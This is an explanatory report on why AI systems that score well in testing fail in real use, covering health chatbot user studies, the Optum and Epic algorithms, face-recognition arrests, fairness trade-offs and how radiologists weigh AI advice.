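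Participants also made poor use of the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

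The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people with LLMs. If a third of LLM users succeed, that corresponds to a success rate of about 47% in the control group. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Around 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for guessing and an average of 56.3% for the models alone.

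The control group had help too, so this doesn't mean a chatbot is worse than no help at all. The participants were healthy people acting out common complaints. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to.

### Why benchmarks and simulated users missed the problem

A hospital could not have predicted these results from exam scores. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with its users' results, scenario by scenario. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a course of action. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so the exam scores didn't show which scenarios users would do worst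 on.

Developers sometimes replace human testers with a second LLM that plays the user, which is cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing a course of action, and no higher at naming conditions.

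Using an LLM to review conversations after launch has a similar weakness. *UXBench* (2026) tested whether 26 models could tell which interactions with AI assistants users had liked or disliked. All 26 leaned towards favourable judgements. GPT-5.2 recognised 85% of the interactions that users liked but only 65% of those they disliked. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 93% and 52%, so a company relying on it to find interactions that users disliked would miss nearly half of them.

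Tests without users can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, and found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test made the system answer with a letter from A to D and stopped it from asking questions.

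They gave five other models 17 cases of their own, both in this exam format and as messages like those a patient might type. Average accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the messages. Given a case of an asthma emergency, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong letter in all 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

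The objection weakens the 52% figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access the product, and when they loosened the original test's prompts, some models improved and others got worse. Researchers also wrote the patient messages in their study, and the models couldn't ask questions.

The two teams disagree about what would happen with real patients. According to Digital Health Insights, the original researchers argued that a tool that fails with well-organised information is unlikely to do better with incomplete or contradictory descriptions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real conversation lets the chatbot ask for what is missing, so it could do better or worse. The conversations Bean and colleagues read give each side some support, since most of the incomplete first messages stayed incomplete but some people added symptoms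 later.

### What user studies with newer models show

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old, and today's models may be better at asking questions. Strong evidence from members of the public using 2026 models is scarce, but *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) is a large study of doctors. The researchers built 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and asked 101 generalist physicians in the United States to write treatment plans for six cases each. For two cases the physicians could use only conventional resources, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any tool.

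Access to AI improved the plans. But some physicians didn't use it, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it. They left out many of its appropriate suggestions and scored below leading models working alone. Even professionals using better models therefore still left good advice out of their final decisions.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose written cases with or without an LLM. Students with the LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students probably know which findings to give the LLM and can judge whether its suggested diagnosis fits, so a hospital can't assume that results from people with medical training will hold for patients.

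Patients' opinions of a chatbot may not reveal how good its medical answers are. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the three systems, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably, with little difference. The panels were tiny, but a hospital that chose a chatbot by patient satisfaction could easily end up with a medically weaker one.

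Andrew Bean, lead author of the UK study, told The Star that chatbots should ask patients for the missing facts. Patients may not mind the extra questions. In interviews and tests for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), laypeople valued a chatbot that asked for context first, even when it took several turns to get an answer.

### Four ways a system can fail

The chatbots in the UK study had the necessary medical knowledge, but organisations also buy systems that can't do the job at all. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that even critics of AI tend to assume it works. A debate about whether a hiring tool is fair often skips the question of whether it can identify good employees. To show how systems fail, the researchers sorted 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 into four groups. These cases illustrate the kinds of failure but can't show how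 common each is, because they came from a database that journalists helped compile.

Some tasks are impossible. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would predict criminality from a person's face, although a face contains no such information. Other tasks make sense in principle but need data that nobody has. Predictive policing would need an accurate record of where and when crimes happen, but police records depend on which victims come forward and where officers patrol.

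Engineering failures come from how developers design or build a system. Idaho used a formula to set limits on Medicaid support for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers built the formula after they had to discard two-thirds of the historical records because of entry errors and data that made no sense. A system can also lack a safeguard. Idaho officials reviewed appeals, but they considered questioning the formula's result beyond their authority and expertise.

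A system may also work in testing and fail after deployment, when conditions change or people use it in ways its designers didn't plan for. Google's search once answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do, because its language model missed the word "not". Its designers could have expected such a question, but designers have less control over the material users supply. Las Vegas police, for instance, used unsuitable photos in almost half of their face-recognition searches in one year, which greatly increased the risk of a false match.

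The fourth group is communication failures, in which developers or sellers misrepresent the system. The start-up ScaleFactor attracted investors with software that would supposedly replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work, and some customers received books full of errors.

These groups overlap, and the remedy depends on the type of failure. Better engineering could have fixed Idaho's formula, but it can't enable a system to tell from a face whether someone is a criminal.

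### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

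Raji and colleagues treat the case as a sign of insufficient testing before release. The hospitals could also have run the model silently on their own patients and compared its warnings with later diagnoses before showing any to staff. In 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures don't describe the current product, but they show how far a vendor's accuracy figure can be from the accuracy a hospital gets. The next section covers why a tool loses accuracy in a new population.

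### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

A police face-recognition system compares a photo with a database and returns the candidates who look most similar. The database may not contain the person in the photo, but the system can still find someone who resembles them, and a larger database makes a close resemblance more likely. Officers need separate evidence, such as a phone record or a witness who saw the crime, before they can treat a candidate as a suspect.

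Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. The document that came with the match described it as only a lead and not grounds for arrest. Police had then shown a line-up that included Williams's photo to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had only watched the recording and had not seen the theft herself.

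The line-up added almost nothing to the case against Williams, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had already selected him because he resembled the man in the recording, and the contractor was judging the same resemblance. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he had not committed. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest people based solely on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that directly followed one.

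The number of false candidates also depends on a similarity threshold, which buyers may not know how to set. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of the US Congress with a database of police mugshots. At the default setting, the system wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%. But Raji and colleagues found that the company's blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80% or 85%, while the advice to raise the threshold was deep in manuals that users didn't read. At least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the setting.

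### Misleading claims and the regulator

Buyers usually know less about a system than its seller does, and some sellers take advantage of this. Raji and colleagues describe how IBM promoted Watson as an answer to a wide range of health care problems, although it may only have been able to help with particular tasks. The MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on its Watson project and ended it without results.

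The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim about a product if it shows that the claim was misleading and likely to affect customers' decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never having tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such comparisons without evidence.

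Such actions come after customers have paid, and they depend on a claim being false. A vendor that truthfully reports a high exam score has made no false claim, even if patients get worse answers from the product.

### Why organisations notice problems late

Vendors and developers often control the information a buyer would need. When people in Idaho asked why their Medicaid support had suddenly fallen, the state told the ACLU that the formula was a trade secret. The formula's flaws became public only after a court in a class action ordered the state to disclose it.

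Published research doesn't always provide enough evidence to judge how a system will perform in use. Raji and colleagues cite a review of studies comparing AI with clinicians at reading medical images. Of the 81 studies that were not randomised trials, half used four experts or fewer as the human comparison, and more than 90% did not give full access to their data and code.

Some organisations act on a system's results without being able to check them. In 2014, BBC journalists found that some international students in the UK had paid or persuaded others to take their English exams. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for more cases, and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check the results and had not yet asked an outside expert. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.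 If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 tests classed as invalid, the system misclassified between about 340 and 10,000 of them.

Managers who approve a purchase may also have different concerns from the people who will use the system. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten papers on why organisations adopt AI. All ten discussed the quality or availability of data, and four discussed saving money or time. The researchers interviewed 16 people with experience of AI in medicine, law, journalism and public services, who also worried about who would be liable for a mistake and whether they could question the output. A lawyer pointed out that a defence attorney can cross-examine an expert about a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not an AI risk score.

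A hospital may therefore pay for a tool that its doctors rarely open, and neither a count of licences nor an accuracy test would reveal this. The version tested can also differ from the version people use. Wu and colleagues tested several medical AI products both by hand, as a doctor would use them, and through the automated connection that benchmarks normally use. Wherever they could compare the two, the results by hand were worse. They ran the two sets at somewhat different times, so updates may explain part of the gap.

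Organisations would notice many of these problems if they tracked what happened after each piece of advice, but few studies do this. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on chatbots for assessing symptoms relied mainly on users' own reports of their use. Some experiments in the review asked whether people intended to follow the advice or see a doctor, but didn't observe whether they did. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* cites an earlier review of 519 evaluations of LLMs in health care, of which only 5% used real patient data.

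Without records that reveal a system's mistakes, the people it harms may have to discover them. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. If officials had checked a random sample of the accusations by hand before demanding any money, they could have found the high error rate much sooner.

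A hospital that uses a chatbot to advise patients would need to follow some of them after the conversation, because a patient can make a wrong decision after asking an incomplete question, getting a bad answer or ignoring good advice. If the hospital records only the chatbot's answers, it can't tell whether a patient left out important details or had a milder illness. It would have to compare the conversation with what a doctor later found, and ask the patient what they did in between.

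## What a system misses about the social setting

Suppose a company wants software to pick out good job applicants. Its developers must define a good employee by something the company has on record, such as sales or punctuality. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that choosing punctuality could penalize poorer employees, who may live farther from work and arrive late more often because of traffic or bad public transport. If immigrants are poorer on average, the software would rank them lower even when they do better work.

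Developers who build a system to rate employees by arrival time may get the arithmetic right, but they have replaced a question about good work with one about punctuality, and their data leave out the reasons people are late. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "congruency" for the match between a real problem and the version a system works on. A close match is harder to achieve in allocating health care than in chess, where people agree on what counts as success, because in health care they often don't.

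### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the problem to abstraction, the practice of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Computer science students learn abstraction in their first course, and it lets programmers use one method to predict loan defaults, reoffending or poor job performance. The paper describes five traps that developers fall into when they ignore the people and institutions around a system.

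The framing trap is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. A developer may guarantee that a bail tool treats racial groups alike, but judges make the decisions and don't always follow the tool. Suppose the tool recommends cash bail for 30% of Black and 30% of white arrestees, and a judge follows every recommendation for Black arrestees but rejects a third of those for white arrestees. The tool's recommendations still meet the guarantee, but the judge sets cash bail for 30% of Black arrestees and only 20% of white arrestees.

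Developers fall into the portability trap when they move a system to a setting that works differently. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed. The engineers had allowed for different electrical sockets, but not for how villagers might share a generator or how they metered and paid for electricity. Selbst and colleagues expect similar trouble when someone moves code labelled "fair" from hiring to criminal justice, or even from one court district to another.

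The formalism trap is mistaking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a social concept. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has an 80% rule for hiring: if an employer accepts 25% of applicants from the most successful group, it should accept at least 20% of applicants from every other group. Researchers turned this into a formula for measuring bias. But in law, the rule is only the first step. The employer can reply that its hiring test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. Software that checks only the percentages leaves out these later steps.

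A new tool can also change how people around it behave, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians already in a power struggle began to contest who could run the machines and interpret the results. Risk scores could affect sentencing more subtly, because judges weigh risk among other reasons for a sentence but may give it more weight simply because it comes with a number.

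The solutionism trap means overlooking that the best answer may involve no new technology. Bail tools predict who will miss a court date, and Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing court is a sign of poverty. If people stay away because they can't afford the bus fare or a day off work, the court could help them attend by sending reminders, paying for travel or moving the hearing, whereas a more accurate score would not help.

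Selbst and colleagues argue from examples, so the paper can't show how common each trap is. Some ways data lose context are easier to measure.

### What child-welfare workers knew

Unobservables, the facts a person can see but the system's data lack, matter in child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives these workers a risk score based on more than 100 variables from county records, such as those on jail, public welfare and health. The score leaves out what the caller alleges. A worker who hears that a child has a fresh injury, or that the caller is fighting the parent for custody, knows something the score can't reflect.

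A software fault let researchers test how much this knowledge helps. The tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers also had access to county records, so the call may not have been their only clue. The result comes from one trained workforce, so people elsewhere might not notice such errors.

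*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. With the tool alone, the share of reported children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points under the workers' decisions. Workers told the researchers that they considered the family's whole situation and tried to make up for the score's limitations. The smaller gap doesn't prove that more of the right children got help, because it measures only the share of reported children in each group that the county investigated.

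The county could add some of the missing facts to its records, but only those someone had thought of in advance. Some social workers would rather not have such a score at all. Wassall and colleagues interviewed 13 people in UK social work, and all of them disliked the idea of algorithms for making decisions about cases, though they were interested in AI that would reduce paperwork. The researchers recruited them through a professional association, partly by advertising, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part.

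### When the record stands in for the thing itself

The Allegheny score also depends on a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Nobody has a complete record of harm to children, so the developers trained the tool to predict later events that the county does record, such as placement in foster care. Courts have the same problem when they use police records to predict who will reoffend.

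Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 20% of each group commit one further offence. Police record half of the offences by group A and a quarter of those by group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share of offences that police record | one half | one quarter |
| Reoffenders in the data | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |

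A tool trained on these data will rate group A as twice as risky, although the two groups behave alike. The predictions will look accurate if the court checks them against later police records, because those records have the same gap. Collecting more of these records won't help, so the court would need another source, such as a survey of crimes people had experienced or committed.

The tool's measured error rates will be wrong too. In group A, 900 people are recorded as not reoffending, but 100 of them did. In group B, 150 of the 950 people recorded as not reoffending did. If the tool flagged any of these 250 people as dangerous, an evaluator would count a correct warning as a false alarm.

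Predictions can widen the gap in the records. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with average crime. They record more crime there than elsewhere, and a system trained on those records may send them back to find still more.

Developers often add as many variables as they can, but with a bad proxy this can make predictions worse. Suppose groups A and B are two neighbourhoods and the tool knows nothing else about their residents. Without addresses, it gives everyone a risk of 7.5%, which is too low but at least equal. With addresses, it gives 10% and 5%, which predicts police records better but misrepresents who is more likely to offend. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* derives a general rule that developers should leave out a variable if, after accounting for the others, it is correlated with the proxy and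 the real outcome in opposite directions.

### Health costs and health needs

The best-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a team of nurses. Places are limited, so they use an algorithm to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm from the company Optum, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

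The algorithm used insurance claims from one year to predict each patient's medical costs in the next. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

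The difference arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Any of these could reduce spending on a sick patient, whom the algorithm would then rate as healthy. When the researchers simulated a selection that removed the difference in health between Black and white patients at the cut-off, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

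The researchers then trained three algorithms of their own on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each algorithm rated as highest risk.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
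| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each algorithm was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find. A hospital comparing them by costs would have chosen the one trained on costs, which found the fewest chronic conditions and the fewest Black patients.

Optum repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

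Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, it said that the score was only one of several inputs and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. But in Obermeyer and colleagues' data, 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the bias.

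### What has changed since 2019

New York's regulators wrote to the company soon after the study came out, telling it to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the findings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A 2024 federal rule forbids health care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. This part of the rule took effect in May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

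AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. Optum's algorithm used age and sex, so the duty would cover it. But a hospital that searched only for tools using race would miss it, because the bias came from what the algorithm predicted rather than from race as an input.

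A court has since struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed that it would keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination. The Justice Department, however, withdrew its own rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a racial group in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Those rules had applied to the organisations it funds, including police departments. Because the two departments' rules are separate, hospitals and police forces may now face different standards for the same kind of bias.

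The problem with using healthcare costs as a measure of health has become easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduced a method that identified it using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of the available data. A single hospital could collect that many records, but it would still need a measure of health to compare with costs.

Removing race from an algorithm doesn't reliably remove bias and can add some. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) studied predictions of colorectal cancer. Family history is an important predictor of this disease, but family history records were less reliable for Black participants, and an algorithm without race underestimated their risk. Including race helped account for this difference in data quality, and the share of Black participants in the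 higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels make it hard to measure a judge's accuracy, and they also distort a tool's training data. Suppose 100 arrestees have identical records. Half have steady jobs, which the judge hears about but the records omit. If the court released everyone, 10% of those with jobs and 40% of those without would reoffend, or 25% overall. The judge releases only those with jobs, so the reoffending rate in the data is 10%.

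A tool trained on these data will give all 100 people a risk of 10%. If the court relies on that score and releases them all, 25 will reoffend instead of the 10 it expected. The whole group looks safer in the data than it is because the judge made good use of information that the data don't include.

Differences between judges offer a partial way around this. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the fact that some judges release more people than others with similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can let a tool pick 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. They know the outcomes in both groups because the judges released everyone in them. But the method can test only extra detentions,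 not what would have happened if the tool had released people whom even the lenient judge held.

A welfare office that investigates only suspicious claims has the same difficulty, because it learns nothing about errors in the rest. It could also investigate a small random sample. Courts can't easily do the equivalent, because they would have to release some defendants whom a judge considers dangerous.

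### A new population

Even a tool trained on good data can fail when it is used on a different group of people. The simplest reason is that the problem may be more or less common in the new group. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for 80% of patients who have the condition and 10% of those who don't. On a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients will produce 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of alerts are correct. On a ward where only 2% have it, the same software will produce 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so just 14% are correct. Nurses on the second ward have good reason to take the alert less seriously.

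Differences in how common sepsis was can't fully explain why Epic's sepsis model had a lower AUC at the University of Michigan than in the company's own figures. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it stays the same if sepsis merely becomes rarer. Something else must have differed, such as how hard it was to tell patients with sepsis from those without it, how each test defined sepsis, or which warnings counted as early enough.

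Statisticians have methods for adapting a model to a new population, but Selbst and colleagues argue that these treat a change of setting as only a shift in the data. Two courts may have similar defendants and still differ in what local people consider fair. A court can also change how its defendants behave. If it starts sending reminders and more people turn up, a tool trained on older cases will overestimate the risk of a missed hearing until someone retrains it.

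### Why some disparities can't all disappear at once

Better data would still leave a choice between measures of fairness. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Both can be right, as Chouldechova (2017) explained in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* with this relation:

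false positive rate = [p/(1−p)] · [(1−PPV)/PPV] · (1−FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

The relation follows from counting flags. If a share p of the group reoffends, the tool correctly flags a share p(1−FNR) of the group. A fraction PPV of all flags are correct and 1−PPV are wrong, so multiplying by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1−p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

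Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 350 | 210 |
| Other people the tool flags | 233 | 140 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

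Developers could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 20% by cutting its wrong flags from 233 to 100. If the tool still caught 350 reoffenders, its PPV for that group would be 78%, so a flag would mean a higher risk in that group than in the other. If they instead held the PPV at 60%, the tool could flag only 150 of the 500 reoffenders, and its false negative rate would be 70% in one group and 30% in the other. At least one of the three measures has to differ between the groups unless the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false accusations.

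Mathematics can't determine which error rate to equalise. Selbst and colleagues suggest considering how each error affects people. When software screens job applications, a false positive means an extra interview for the employer, while a false negative ends the applicant's chances. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone locked up, so there may be a stronger case for equalising false positive rates.

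Inaccurate records can also create the conflict between fairness measures. In the policing example, the two groups reoffended equally often, but the data showed base rates of 10% and 5%. A developer using those data would face a trade-off that better records would remove.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into several of these problems with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on it in 2025. The city chose a model whose workings staff could inspect and excluded gender, nationality and age from it. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the cases in the training data, and the difference largely disappeared in their tests.

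When the city then tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model showed a bias in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped the project.

Smart Check's developers had trained it on past investigations, which covered people whom officials had already chosen to examine. New applicants may have differed from them in ways the adjustment didn't account for. The pilot was also fairly small, so the reversal may have been partly due to chance. Either way, the developers had removed a disparity from one set of data, but that didn't guarantee there would be none in the next.

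Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, objected to the city using such a model on applicants at all, so equal error rates wouldn't have answered its objection.

### People miss context too

Defenders of algorithms can reply that a human decision-maker may overlook the same facts and add their own prejudices. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its past admissions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the human selectors had. A medical journal said the program was "merely reflecting" bias "already in the system".

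A recorded rule is also easier to examine than a person's judgment. An investigator can give a program two applications that differ only in the name and see whether the results differ. A human selector asked to judge both would probably recognize the test. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias in Optum's algorithm because they had its inputs, predictions and target. Changing the target removed most of the bias for millions of patients, which no single correction would have done if thousands of doctors had been making their own choices.

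This advantage depends on access, which companies often refuse. An audit also needs a measure of the real outcome that doesn't share the proxy's faults. Optum's algorithm passed when judged by costs, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. Courts rarely have comparable data on crimes that police never recorded.

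## How people combine AI advice with their own judgement

A child-welfare worker who learns something that a risk score leaves out has to decide how much to adjust the score. A doctor who reads an X-ray and then sees an AI's estimate for the same patient has the same problem. Probability theory gives an exact answer, but only if they know how strong each piece of evidence is and how much the two overlap.

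### The odds calculation

The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

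The AI then gives a result that is six times as common in patients with the disease. The two findings are independent if, among patients with the disease and among patients without it, seeing one finding makes the other no more likely. In that case the doctor simply multiplies again:

odds = (1/9) × 4 × 6 = 24/9,

which is a probability of 73%.

But the AI may be responding to the same shadow as the doctor. If its evidence already includes everything the doctor saw, the doctor's factor of 4 is part of the AI's factor of 6 and should count only once. The odds are then 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI's result should raise the doctor's estimate by 9 percentage points, but a doctor who treats it as independent evidence raises it by 42. Many real cases fall between these two, because the AI detects things the doctor missed and the doctor knows things that are not in the image.

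Double counting can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's result is based on the whole image, including the shadow, and is only twice as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The doctor has already multiplied the odds by 4 because of the shadow, but the whole image supports a factor of only 2. The estimate should therefore fall from 31% to 18%. A doctor who multiplies the odds by another 2 will instead raise it to 47%.

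### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how professionals handle this problem. In its experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's health system. They saw the X-rays either alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, which the radiologists could also see, while the history contained information the AI didn't have.

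The radiologists used a slider to rate how likely each possible finding was. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the ratings with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the AI changed each radiologist's estimates.

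The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and theirs would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to it on average, but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average showed little change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI helped when it gave a very low probability of disease, but did harm when its prediction was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and hurt those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

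To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds rule with adjustable weights:

final odds = (factor from the AI)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d.

An ideal reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and would first correct the AI's factor for any overlap. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, with no correction for overlap. With b at 0.26, a result that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only about 1.6. The researchers call this underweighting "automation neglect".

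In the shadow example, a doctor using these weights would go from 31% to 44%, close to the correct 40% for complete overlap. The two mistakes partly cancel, because giving the AI little weight limits the error from double counting. This doesn't happen when the AI's result should lower the estimate. In the case where the correct answer was 18%, a doctor using the same weights would raise the estimate from 31% to 37%.

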